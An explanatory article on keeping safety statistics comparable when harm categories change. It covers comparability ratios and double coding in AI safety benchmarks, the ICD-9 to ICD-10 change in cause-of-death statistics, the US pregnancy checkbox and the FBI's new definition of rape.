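# Keeping safety metrics comparable when harm categories change

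## How a change of categories breaks a trend

Safety statistics count harms by category. Police forces count offences, health agencies count causes of death, social media companies count posts that break their rules, and AI companies count harmful answers from their systems. Each count depends on a taxonomy, which is a list of categories with definitions and rules for assigning cases to them. Organisations revise their taxonomies as laws, products and harms change. A figure can then rise or fall because a definition changed, even if the amount of harm did not. Statisticians call the point where the counting method changes a series break. Figures from before and after a break are not directly comparable.

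Take an invented company that tests its chatbot once a year on 10,000 requests. In year 1 its reviewers find 200 harmful answers, a rate of 2.0%. The company then rewrites its definition of harm, and in year 2 the reviewers find 150 harmful answers in 10,000, or 1.5%. The published rate has fallen by 25%. Now suppose the reviewers go back over the year-2 answers with the old definition in hand, and find 240, or 2.4%. Harm as the company first defined it rose by 20%. The new definition yields 0.625 times as many cases as the old one (150 ÷ 240), which more than hides the rise. In symbols:

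reported change = real change × effect of the new definition

150/200 = 240/200 × 150/240

0.75 = 1.2 × 0.625

The identity holds for any number in place of 240, because that number cancels, so a reader who has only the published 200 and 150 cannot separate the two factors. Harm may have held steady while the new definition removed a quarter of the cases (1 × 0.75), or harm may have halved while the new definition caught 50% more cases (0.5 × 1.5). To find out which happened, someone has to classify some of the same cases under both sets of rules, which is called double coding. The resulting figure of 0.625 is a comparability ratio, which health statisticians use when the international list of causes of death changes.

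The reviewers could also have applied the new definition to the year-1 answers. If they found 140 harmful answers, the definition's effect would be 0.70 (140 ÷ 200), and harm under the new definition would have risen by 7% (150 ÷ 140). Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the number of answers that only the old definition covers grew faster than the rest, from 60 to 90. A comparability ratio is therefore specific to the year and mix of cases used to calculate it.

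The ratio also reflects only the net change. It would still be 0.625 if the new definition dropped 100 of the 240 answers and added 10 that the old one did not cover. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes measuring the gross change as "taxonomy drift", the share of a fixed set of prompts and answers whose category changes under a revision. In this example, it would be 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%.

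If each year's answers are a separate random sample, the rise from 2.0% to 2.4% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, as large as the rise itself, so it could be due to chance. The drop from 2.4% to 1.5% has a margin of only about 0.2 points because it compares the same answers under two definitions. For this reason, the effect of changing a definition is often easier to measure than the trend.

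### The kinds of revision

Official statisticians have standard terms for revisions to categories. Assoumou Ndong (2023), in *Generic Statistical Information Model*, separates "virtual" changes, which affect only a category's code or wording, from "real" changes, which alter what belongs in it. When the international list of industries renamed "Construction of buildings" to "Construction of residential and non-residential buildings", the category's scope and the data series stayed the same. Statistics Canada advises its users to watch for real changes. The table applies this distinction to invented harm categories.

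| Revision | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "Self-harm" becomes "suicide and self-harm", under the same rules | None needed |
| Merging | "Hate speech" and "harassment" become "abuse" | Add up the old figures |
| Splitting | "Illegal activity" becomes "drugs" and "weapons" | Add up the new figures to continue the old series; new data for the past of each part |
| Moving cases | Threats go from "violence" to "harassment" | Add the two categories together; new data for either alone |
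| Narrowing | "Medical advice" counts only if it could injure someone | New data |
| Widening | "Sexual content" takes in suggestive fiction | New data |
| Adding a category | "Voice-cloning fraud" joins the list | New data |
| Dropping a category | "Copyright" leaves the list | Subtract it from the old totals |

Adding or subtracting category counts works only if each answer has only one label. If reviewers filed some answers under both "hate speech" and "harassment", those answers appear twice in the sum, and the company needs a record of the overlap.

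When the repair needs new data, the amount of work depends on whether the category narrowed or widened. If it narrowed, the invented company would only have to reread the 200 answers it once judged harmful. If it widened, any of the 9,800 answers that passed might now count as harmful, so reviewers would have to check those as well, or a sample of them.

How a new category affects the total depends on where its cases were counted before. If they were counted under a catch-all "other", the new category only splits the old one and the total stays the same, but if they weren't counted, the total grows. Assoumou Ndong reports just one outright creation (social network sites) and no deletions in the latest revision of the industry list, because that list is meant to have a place for every business. In harm taxonomies, by contrast, most answers fall into no category, so adding or dropping a category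 usually changes the headline figure.

All of these revisions can be written as a crosswalk, a table showing which old categories correspond to which new ones. *Linking of classifications by linear mappings*, a paper from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, reduces the changes to four (birth, death, split and fusion) and treats each as a matrix. Moving cases from one category to another is a split followed by a fusion. In matrix form, each entry in the crosswalk is the share of an old category that goes to a new one. If every entry is 0 or 1, old figures can be added together to get the new ones. An entry such as 0.7 has to come from double coding, which means labelling the same cases under both the old and new categories.

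US statisticians made the same distinction in the Economic Classification Policy Committee's *The Impact of Classification Revisions on Time Series* (1993). An agency can retabulate its whole history with modest effort if it regroups only the upper levels of a taxonomy, but not if it regroups cases at the lowest level. Some AI taxonomies now build on this distinction. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for judging AI agents, keeps three top-level dimensions fixed (where a risk comes from, how the agent fails, what harm follows) and lets the categories beneath them vary, so that results stay comparable at the top level. They stay comparable as long as no lower-level revision changes which cases count as harmful.

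Collecting new data can be expensive. After a 1987 revision of US industry codes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to survey and reclassify about 800,000 of the 5.7 million units on its business register, and the conversion cost $9.8 million over five years. The committee also warned against using ratios from a single year to re-estimate past figures under the new rules, a practice called back-casting. There is less reason to think a ratio holds the further back it is applied. An AI company that has kept its old answers is in a better position because it can have them graded again.

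### Breaks that have nothing to do with categories

A trend can break even when the categories stay the same. The instrument used to collect the data may change, as when a hospital replaces the blank space on its incident form with tick-boxes and staff report more injuries under the same definition. Coverage may change, as when a company starts to include its business customers' traffic in figures that used to describe only its own app. The effort put into finding harm may also change. A platform that doubles its number of reviewers will find more harmful content even if the amount on the platform is the same.

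Each of these changes needs its own remedy. When a category changes, reviewers can reclassify the cases already on file. That doesn't work for a new questionnaire, because nobody knows how last year's respondents would have answered it. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010) recommends running the old and new surveys at the same time in that case, as the US did for its Current Population Survey. Without a parallel run, statisticians can fit a model to the series and estimate the jump, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how the series would have moved otherwise. When coverage changes, the remedy is a recount limited to those who reported in both years. When reviewing effort changes, it helps to publish how many cases the reviewers examined, but a rate computed from that number is reliable only if they chose cases at random. If they start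 with the most suspicious posts, they will find a smaller share of violations the further they go.

In the extended identity, the reported change equals the real change multiplied by one factor each for category, instrument, coverage and effort. These factors are hard to separate when several change at once. Suppose the example company had replaced its reviewers with an AI model at the same time as it changed its definition. The 0.625 would then combine both effects, but a further count could separate them. Suppose the model applies the old definition to the year-2 answers and finds 300 where the reviewers found 240. The new grader then raises the count by a factor of 1.25, and the new definition halves it (1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625).

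### How an AI safety test produces a score

A typical test has five parts. Testers write a set of prompts, many of them requests that a safe system should refuse. They send the prompts to the system and store its answers. A policy sets out which answers count as harmful, and in which category. A grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each answer breaks the policy. The score summarizes those decisions, most simply as the percentage of harmful answers. HarmBench, a public test, has 400 prompts in seven categories, so 40 harmful answers give a score of 10%.

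*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes how models increasingly refuse requests written to trip up older ones, until the test no longer distinguishes one model from another. Testers then write harder prompts, and an unchanged model gets a worse score. Changing the number of prompts in each category would also change the overall percentage. HarmBench, for example, has 100 prompts on copyright and 25 on harassment.

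The answers depend on the model under test and on how testers run it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide written mainly for tests of ability, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks outside testers to record how much reasoning the model may do, which provider runs it and whether its safeguards are on. Results also depend on how many times testers try each prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time will do so at least once in ten independent tries about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

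The policy defines the harm categories, and test makers use different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying safety policies, checked items from several public datasets against a single policy and had to reverse some of the original labels. It attributes many of these reversals to different assumptions about harm rather than to errors in the datasets.

Rewording a grader's instructions can change a safety metric even when the definition of harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to the HarmBench prompts and had one AI model grade them under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Zhang had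 no human verdicts to show which wording was most accurate. Still, a company that reworded its grader's instructions between two reports could produce a change as large as DeepSeek V3's without changing its model or its policy.

The cheapest way to double code is to have a model regrade the old answers, but it is not clear that models follow a new definition. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders altered definitions of what is unsafe and found that they mostly kept applying their own. According to Reynolds's account of the results, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts where the new definitions required changing more than 15%. In the invented example, a grader that made a third of the necessary changes would reduce the 240 to 210, giving a ratio of 0.875.

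In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found that verdicts changed far more. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond what repeating the test would do, although a larger grader, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess. Weng and colleagues varied how much risk the policy tolerates, while Alloula and colleagues also changed which subjects count as unsafe. Changing the subjects is closer to revising categories, so Alloula and colleagues' result is more worrying here. A company that uses a model to regrade would do well to have people check a sample.

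The final averaging step can also change a score, because an average over all answers can differ from an average over categories even when the verdicts are identical. For comparisons over time, the International Network advises keeping the scoring criteria and the grader the same, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends recording grader versions and scoring rules word for word. A record of the settings shows that something changed, but measuring the effect of that change requires a comparison with everything else held fixed.

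### Why organisations do not simply freeze their categories

A taxonomy that never changed would cause no series breaks, but it would gradually stop describing the world. New laws create new duties to test for, and *AIR-BENCH Live* argues that a fixed list cannot represent novel harms. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for flagging unsafe text, began with six categories and later adopted a list of 13 hazards. Without such revisions, new cases accumulate in catch-all categories. The old US industry code for miscellaneous business services covered convention bureaus, telemarketing and wig styling, and the Economic Classification Policy Committee saw little loss in breaking such an uninformative series. In a draft handbook on presenting data, the OECD likewise accepts that a clean break can be better than keeping outdated categories.

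The committee quoted the statistician Peter Struijs, who said that a constantly changing instrument cannot measure change, "but not changing it reduces the significance of information on the industrial structure". Others, including the economist Edward Denison, thought agencies revised categories too readily. Denison argued that past US revisions had often broken series for no notable gain. The committee had no data on how badly breaks affected the people who use the figures, so it relied on judgement.

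Makers of AI safety tests have less guidance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality* and noted that the field has no agreed norms for when to revise or retire a test. One developer updated his test regularly and gave each published dataset an estimated "expiration date". The other four had not updated their tests since publication and had no plans to, mostly because they lacked money, time or any sign that people were using the tests.

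## Causes of death: the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10

Double coding and the comparability ratio come from mortality statistics. Countries classify causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. It dates from 1893 and went through ten revisions in the twentieth century, according to *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998, and ICD-10 from 1999 on. To measure the effect of the switch, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), classified most of one year's deaths under both revisions. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results.

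ICD-9 had about 5,000 categories and ICD-10 has about 8,000. ICD-10 split heart attack, a single category in ICD-9, into six according to the part of the heart affected, and merged three categories for high blood pressure into one. It moved septic shock from a chapter of ill-defined symptoms to septicemia (blood poisoning). It also renamed "suicide" "intentional self-harm", which barely changed the count. The revision also changed the rules for deciding which of several conditions on a death certificate counts as the cause. The large drop in recorded pneumonia deaths came more from these rule changes than from any change to the categories.

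### How each death gets a single cause

A US death certificate has two parts for medical causes. In Part I the doctor writes the final condition on line (a), whatever led to it on line (b), and so on back to the start of the chain. Part II is for other conditions that contributed to the death. Most statistics count only the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain.

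If the doctor has filled in the form correctly, the underlying cause is on the lowest line used in Part I. Coders accept it as long as it could plausibly have led to everything above it, a rule known as the General Principle. But doctors sometimes write the chain in reverse order, continue it into Part II, or enter only "cardiac arrest". WHO has further rules for these cases:

- Under Rule 1, coders look for a chain that ends in the first condition listed and take the start of that chain.
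- Under Rule 2, they take the first condition listed if there is no such chain.
- Under Rule 3, the direct-sequel rule, they check whether the condition chosen so far is a direct consequence of another one anywhere on the certificate. If it is, they take the other one.
- Under later rules they refine the choice, for example by ignoring a vague condition when the certificate also lists a specific one.

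Suppose a doctor writes "pneumonia" in Part I and "stroke" in Part II. The General Principle selects pneumonia. Under ICD-10, coders then treat the pneumonia as a direct consequence of the stroke, and the death counts as a stroke death. Under ICD-9, many such deaths counted as pneumonia deaths. If the doctor had written in Part I that the pneumonia was due to the stroke, the death would have counted as a stroke death under both revisions.

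ICD-9 also had a Rule 3, in similar words, but the detailed coding instructions in ICD-10 treat pneumonia as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions, including heart disease, cancer, chronic lung disease and malnutrition. ICD-9 had treated pneumonia as a consequence of an accident only if the injury was less than four weeks old at death, and ICD-10 dropped that limit. The category for pneumonia stayed the same apart from its code numbers, and doctors did not have to write anything different, yet deaths attributed to pneumonia fell by 30%. Most of these deaths moved to larger categories, where the percentage changes were smaller. Stroke and related diseases gained 6%, chronic lung diseases 5% and cancer less than 1%.

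### The US double-coding study

NCHS chose the deaths of 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes. One of its programs coded each condition on the death certificate, and another applied the selection rules to choose the underlying cause. Staff ran the stored electronic records through ICD-10 versions of both programs and matched each result to the original ICD-9 code by state and certificate number.

The software rejected about 20% of the records, some because they contained terms it did not recognise and others because they involved causes that need careful reading, such as maternal deaths, complications of surgery and some injuries. People had to code these by hand, and by the time of the first report they had finished 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejected records. The study also left out about 40,000 deaths first filed with the cause still under investigation or with a cause that later proved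 wrong. NCHS had corrected the ICD-9 codes for these deaths but not the electronic text that the ICD-10 software read. If the study had included them, a death first filed as "pending" and later ruled a homicide would have appeared to change category because of the revision, when the two codes were actually based on different information.

That left 1,852,671 of 2,314,690 deaths (80%), which were not a random sample. Anderson and colleagues argued that this would rarely matter, because a ratio depends on how deaths move between categories, not on how common each cause is in the sample. But it does matter if the missing deaths would have moved differently. As a precaution, they generally withheld ratios based on fewer than 20 deaths, or on less than half of a cause's deaths.

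A later file, covering 99.1% of deaths from the same year, provides a check on the first report's ratios. Richardson (2006), in *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, used its 2,296,922 double-coded deaths. For influenza and pneumonia, Richardson's counts give a ratio of 0.6974, against 0.6982 in the first report. For viral hepatitis they give 0.71 (2,693 ÷ 3,769), against 0.83. The first file included only 1,346 hepatitis deaths, just over a third, so under its own precaution the first report should have left out that ratio. Its 95% confidence interval for hepatitis, 0.81 to 0.86, excludes the later value because the interval allows for chance but not for a skewed selection of records.

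The software also affected some ratios, because a comparability ratio reflects the new rules as they were applied, including any errors. Errors in the software's decision tables sent some hepatitis and tuberculosis deaths to the wrong ICD-10 category. The ratio for bacterial infections of newborns was 0.91 mainly because of such errors, and Anderson and colleagues expected it to rise above 1 once NCHS fixed them.

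### What the ratios showed

The table gives examples from the first report. Each ratio is the ICD-10 count divided by the ICD-9 count for the same deaths.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | Looser wording accepted |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | Chosen over pneumonia; septic shock moved in |
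| Stroke and related diseases | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.0588 | Chosen over pneumonia |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | Renamed |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 | Cardiac arrest now counts as vague |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.8343 | HIV chosen when both are listed |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | Direct-sequel rule |

A small percentage change can still involve a large number of deaths. Heart disease lost only 1.4% of its deaths, but that was 8,841, almost as many as Alzheimer's disease gained.

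The increase in recorded Alzheimer's deaths came from a change in the wording coders could accept. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so coders put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the additional deaths would have been coded as presenile dementia under ICD-9.

The revision also changed the ranking of causes. When Anderson and colleagues ranked the deaths of 1996 under both lists, the top five stayed the same. Influenza and pneumonia dropped from sixth to seventh, swapping places with diabetes. Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. In Puerto Rico, cancer overtook heart disease as the leading cause of death in 2002, and *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* mentions a study that attributed this to the new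 classification.

Most causes changed much less. CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives final ratios for 26 causes and groups of causes, and 19 of those ratios are within 5% of 1.

### Why NCHS regrouped the old codes first

Before it could calculate these ratios, NCHS had to make the old and new headings match. It had published ICD-9 deaths in a list of 72 causes and planned to publish ICD-10 deaths in a list of 113. The old list included deaths from complications of medical care under "accidents and adverse effects", while the new list has a heading for accidents alone. Dividing the new figure by the old one would have mixed the effect of the new coding rules with that of the narrower heading. The old list also lacked some of the new headings, such as cancer of the pancreas, even though ICD-9 had a code for that disease.

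NCHS therefore went back to the detailed ICD-9 codes and wrote a crosswalk that assigned old codes to each of the 113 new headings. For stroke and related diseases, it took the old range 430–438 and removed 435, the code for brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, because ICD-10 classifies these as diseases of the nervous system. Regrouping corrects every change that can be fixed by adding or removing whole codes. The ratio then measures the remaining changes, such as deaths for which the new rules select a different condition. A few new categories, including "unspecified acute lower respiratory infection", had no ICD-9 equivalent.

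CDC also recalculated its published trends for 1980 to 1998 with the regrouped codes. This reduces the break in 1999 but may affect the earlier break between the eighth and ninth revisions. CDC has not measured the size of any such effect.

### Adjusting a trend

Analysts multiply the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio before comparing it with the 1999 figure. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, in preliminary figures, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio for this cause, 0.6982, gives 64,144, which reduces the fall to 0.7%.

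The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* applies the same method to one state. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, a rise of 19%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the comparability ratio of 1.19 gives 377 (379 with the unrounded ratio), so septicemia deaths hardly changed after adjusting for the new classification.

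The department put a margin of about 4 deaths on the adjusted figure. That margin reflects only the uncertainty in the ratio. The number of deaths in a state also varies by chance from year to year, and the NCHS formula includes both sources of error:

relative error ≈ √[(1/√317)² + (0.0042/1.1949)²] ≈ 5.6%

Here 0.0042 is the standard error of the ratio. The 95% margin on 379 is about 42 deaths, and nearly all of it comes from chance variation in the count of 317. The 1999 count varies in the same way, so a difference of up to about 15% between the two years could be due to chance. The Wisconsin figures show no sign of a rise, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

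The rise in road deaths in the same table is exaggerated because the ratio and the 1999 data rest on different versions of the rules. Under ICD-9, coders assumed that a vehicle accident on a road involved a motor vehicle. Under ICD-10 as first applied, the death certificate had to specify this, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. The US authorities then restored the old assumption for accidents on roads, starting with the preliminary 1999 data, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Wisconsin's table uses the earlier ratio, which reduces the 753 road deaths of 1998 to 642 and makes the 761 deaths of 1999 look like a rise of 19%. With the later ratio, the rise is under 4%.

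The later ratio is probably correct. Under the stricter rule, many road deaths would have counted as "other land transport accidents", which has a ratio of 14.13 in the same table. Multiplying Wisconsin's 9 such deaths in 1998 by that ratio gives about 127 expected deaths in 1999, but the state recorded 32.

### Where the ratios stop working

A category can have a ratio near 1.00 even when the revision moved many deaths into and out of it. In Richardson's data, 1,542 deaths left alcoholic liver disease under ICD-10 and 1,551 others entered it. The ratio is 1.001, although 13% of the deaths in the old category moved elsewhere. This barely affects the national total, but it matters to anyone studying who dies of the disease, because the deaths that entered may involve different groups of people from those that left.

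Ratios can also differ between groups. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.70 for the whole population and 0.76 for infants, while the ratio for septicemia was 1.19 for the whole population and 1.38 for infants. Both differences are larger than chance would explain. CDC warns that its ratios may not suit figures broken down by age, race or sex, because the conditions people die of differ between groups. Other countries may also need their own ratios. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* (2005) gives a set calculated from Canadian deaths in 1999.

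A comparability ratio can go out of date within three years. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded to Alzheimer's disease under ICD-9 rose from 21,397 to 22,725, while those coded to presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Nearly all the presenile dementia deaths would count as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10. Dividing the combined deaths by the Alzheimer's deaths gives a ratio of about 1.56 for 1996 and 1.69 for 1998, and Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

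Wisconsin recorded 513 Alzheimer's deaths in 1998 and 1,169 in 1999. Adjusting for the change with the published ratio of 1.55 leaves a real rise of 47%, while a ratio of 1.9 leaves 20%. The old category also understated the national rise. From 1997 to 1998, Alzheimer's deaths as ICD-9 defined them rose by 1%, but the two categories together rose by 6%.

Richardson studied a different problem, which arises when researchers follow the same people across the change. For each cause, he calculated the share of deaths assigned to it under ICD-10 that were also assigned to it under ICD-9. This share, the sensitivity, ranged from 0.26 for "other land transport accidents" to 1.00, and was above 0.90 for most cancers.

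Low sensitivity can distort a relative risk, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose workers exposed to a chemical are twice as likely as others to die of kidney failure, a cause with a sensitivity of 0.72. If the exposed workers all died before 1999 and the others all died later, ICD-9 would miss 28% of the kidney deaths among the exposed, and the relative risk would come out at 1.44 instead of 2.0. With the dates reversed, it would be 2.78. Deaths in real studies are rarely split so completely by date, and for lung cancer even a complete split changes the relative risk by no more than about 2%. For causes that match poorly, Richardson suggested recoding all the certificates to one revision, which removes the need for a ratio but requires access to the original documents.

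For broad groups of causes, the revision often makes little difference to long trends. *Widening of Socioeconomic Inequalities in U.S. Death Rates, 1993–2001* reports that heart disease deaths among the most educated white men fell by 4.0% a year with adjustment for the revision and 4.2% without it. The difference is small because a fall of about 4% a year over eight years is much larger than a single shift of 1.4%. *Cause-specific inequalities in mortality in Scotland* cites European comparisons that showed a visible break in only about 10% of cases. The adjustment matters most for narrow categories and for comparisons between neighbouring years.

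### The pregnancy checkbox

WHO defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause, other than an accident, that the pregnancy brought about or made worse. US figures on these deaths had two breaks. One was the move to ICD-10, which raised the number by about 14%, according to CDC's final ratio, which is based on only about 300 deaths. Recorded maternal deaths rose by 13% from 1998 to 1999, so the revision can account for the whole increase.

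A change to the death certificate had a much larger effect. Earlier studies had found that certificates often did not mention pregnancy, and as many as half of all maternal deaths could not be identified from the stated causes. In 2003 a new standard certificate added a checkbox to record whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been during the year before. According to CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, states introduced it at different times between 2003 and 2017.

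Because states switched one after another, the national rate climbed gradually and looked like a worsening trend. If they had all switched on the same day, the rate would have jumped once and the cause would have been obvious. *Maternal Mortality in the United States* (2020) explains that NCHS stopped publishing an official rate after 2007 and resumed with the 2018 figures.

NCHS could not add answers to the pregnancy checkbox on old death certificates, so it recoded the deaths of 2015 and 2016 without using the checkbox. It found 8.7 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births (Medical Xpress, 2020). With the checkbox, the rates were 20.9 and 21.8, about two and a half times as high.

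In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) used the states' different starting dates for the pregnancy checkbox to estimate its effect. They then modelled the national maternal mortality rate from 1999 to 2017 as if no state had the checkbox and as if every state did. On average, the checkbox raised the recorded rate by 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. According to COSSA's *NCHS Releases First Estimate of Maternal Mortality in 13 Years*, NCHS concluded that the reported rise was almost entirely due to the way deaths were recorded, and that the true rate had not changed significantly since 1999.

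Some of the added deaths were real maternal deaths that the old form had missed, and others were mistakes. Donna Hoyert, an NCHS scientist, told CBS News that the box was "sometimes checked in error", more often for older women. Even a low error rate matters when the event is rare. In a country with four million births a year, a rate of 10 per 100,000 births means 400 maternal deaths a year. If doctors wrongly tick the box for 0.5% of 100,000 women who die of other causes, they add as many as 500 false maternal deaths to the count. Rossen and colleagues tested error rates of 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%.

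In response, NCHS changed its coding rule, starting with the 2018 data. If the woman was 45 or older, a ticked box is no longer enough to code her death as maternal, and the stated causes must also mention pregnancy. The age limit was previously 55, according to CDC's *Implementation of New Coding Methods*. The official rate for 2018 was 17.4 per 100,000 (Advisory Board, 2020). It is not comparable with the 21.8 for 2016, because the new rule excludes deaths that the earlier estimate included.

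A 2024 study, described in HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox*, challenged the official trend again. Between 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, the maternal death rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 per 100,000 by the official method, but from 10.2 to 10.4 by an alternative method that does not rely on the pregnancy checkbox.

The two methods give nearly the same results for the years before the box existed, so the gap opened afterwards. In 2018–2021, the box alone identified 38% of deaths from direct complications of pregnancy and 87% of deaths from other diseases made worse by pregnancy. Removing those deaths from the official figures leaves a rate of about 10.0, close to the researchers' estimate.

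Whether 10 is the better figure depends on how many of the removed deaths were real. Leaving out the box makes the years more comparable but brings back the undercount that the box was meant to fix. It gives the right trend only if the share of missed deaths has stayed constant. That share may have grown, since a doctor who has ticked a box has less reason to write "pregnancy" among the causes. The official method instead overcounts deaths because of false ticks, which increase with the number of women who die of any cause. That number rose during the Covid-19 pandemic, so part of the official increase after 2018 may be spurious even though the form did not change.

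NCHS accepts in its published guidance that errors with the pregnancy checkbox lead to an overcount of maternal deaths, but it also points to evidence that some still go unrecorded. It continues to use the box for women under 45, requires states to check doubtful records, and has them match some death records with birth records. It advises against using its data to compare rates from before and after the box was introduced, or to study trends during the years when states were adopting it.

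### ICD-11

WHO's ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022, but each country decides when to start using it for deaths. WHO published ICD-10 in 1992, and the United States began using it for deaths in 1999. A team of doctors, statisticians and programmers spent more than seven years preparing for that change. CDC's page of comparability ratios, updated on September 16, 2026, covers only the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Those ratios do not apply to ICD-11, so each country that switches will need to double-code a new set of deaths, preferably from a year close to the change.

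## US crime statistics: a new definition of rape and a new recording system

About 18,000 US police agencies can voluntarily send crime counts to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which has published national figures since 1930. The FBI has made two large changes to these statistics since 2013. It first widened its definition of rape, and published counts under both the old and new definitions for seven years of data. In 2021 it replaced its recording system on a fixed date, though agencies serving about a third of the population were not ready.

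### What the new definition of rape added

For more than 80 years the FBI defined rape as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". The definition that took effect on January 1, 2013 covers "penetration, no matter how slight, of the vagina or anus" by any body part or object, and "oral penetration by a sex organ of another person". Either act counts if it happened "without the consent of the victim".

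The new wording therefore adds male victims, sodomy, assaults with objects, and cases without physical force. The FBI's *New Rape Definition is Effective January 1, 2013* states that the definition also includes victims who cannot consent because of age, incapacity, or the influence of drugs or alcohol.

The FBI could estimate the effect without asking anyone to reclassify old cases. In 2013, 6,328 agencies already used a more detailed format, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which has separate codes for rape, sodomy and sexual assault with an object and records each victim's sex. The FBI's *Rape addendum*, published with the 2013 figures, counted the same offences both ways:

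| Offences recorded by NIBRS agencies, 2013 | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rape, female victims | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape, male victims | not counted | 611 |
| Sodomy | not counted | 7,602 |
| Sexual assault with an object | not counted | 3,043 |
| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

The comparability ratio is 1.417, a rise of 41.7%. The FBI warned that NIBRS agencies were not a representative sample of the country. The first row is the same in both columns because NIBRS already counted victims who were unable to consent, so the ratio does not measure the effect of removing the word "forcibly". An agency that had taken that word literally would see a larger rise.

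### Two counts for the same years

The FBI table *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants* has both national estimates for every year from 2013 to 2019. These are three of them:

| Year | New definition | Old definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 113,695 | 82,109 | 1.38 |
| 2016 | 132,414 | 96,970 | 1.37 |
| 2019 | 139,815 | 98,213 | 1.42 |

With rates under both definitions, readers can separate the effect of the new definition from the trend. Between 2013 and 2019, the rate of recorded rape per 100,000 people rose by 19% under the new definition and by 15% under the old one. Part of the increase may be because victims became more willing to go to the police.

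In the same table, the FBI still used the old count in its total for violent crime, which fell by 4.0% from 2012 to 2013. If the FBI had switched the total to the new definition in 2013 without revising 2012, the published fall would have been 1.4%.

Some of these figures are estimates rather than direct counts. Many agencies could not change their software in time, so some 2013 returns used the old definition and others used the new one. When agencies within a state used different definitions, the FBI published the state's total under the definition that most of them used and converted the other agencies' figures with the NIBRS percentages. At the national ratio, 1,000 rapes under the old definition become 1,417 under the new one, and 1,000 under the new definition become 706 under the old one (26,994 ÷ 38,250). If an agency switched in the middle of the year, the FBI treated its whole year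 as new-definition data.

As with the cause-of-death ratios, a national ratio can be wrong for any one state, and the FBI expected the increase to differ from place to place. According to infoDOCKET (2018), the FBI collected only new-definition data from 2017 on, so the old-definition figures for 2017 to 2019 must come from conversion or from the NIBRS codes. The national ratio is probably steady in part because of how those figures were produced.

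### What ended with the old series

The FBI's newest national release, *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), charts 20 years of rape rates as a single line. The rate rises 36%, from 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013. The accompanying text says that rates "began rising in 2013", and the change of definition appears only in a footnote. In the older table, the rate under the old definition fell from 27.1 in 2012 to 25.9 in 2013.

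The release also describes the 2025 rate of 36.1 as the lowest since 2012. This is true of the published rates, but those up to 2012 use the narrower definition. The lowest of those earlier rates, 26.8 in 2011, would be between 36.4 and 38.1 under the new definition if the ratios of 2013 to 2019 also held then. By this rough estimate, 2025 has the lowest rate of all 20 years. A published count for 2025 under the old definition would have allowed a direct comparison with the earlier years.

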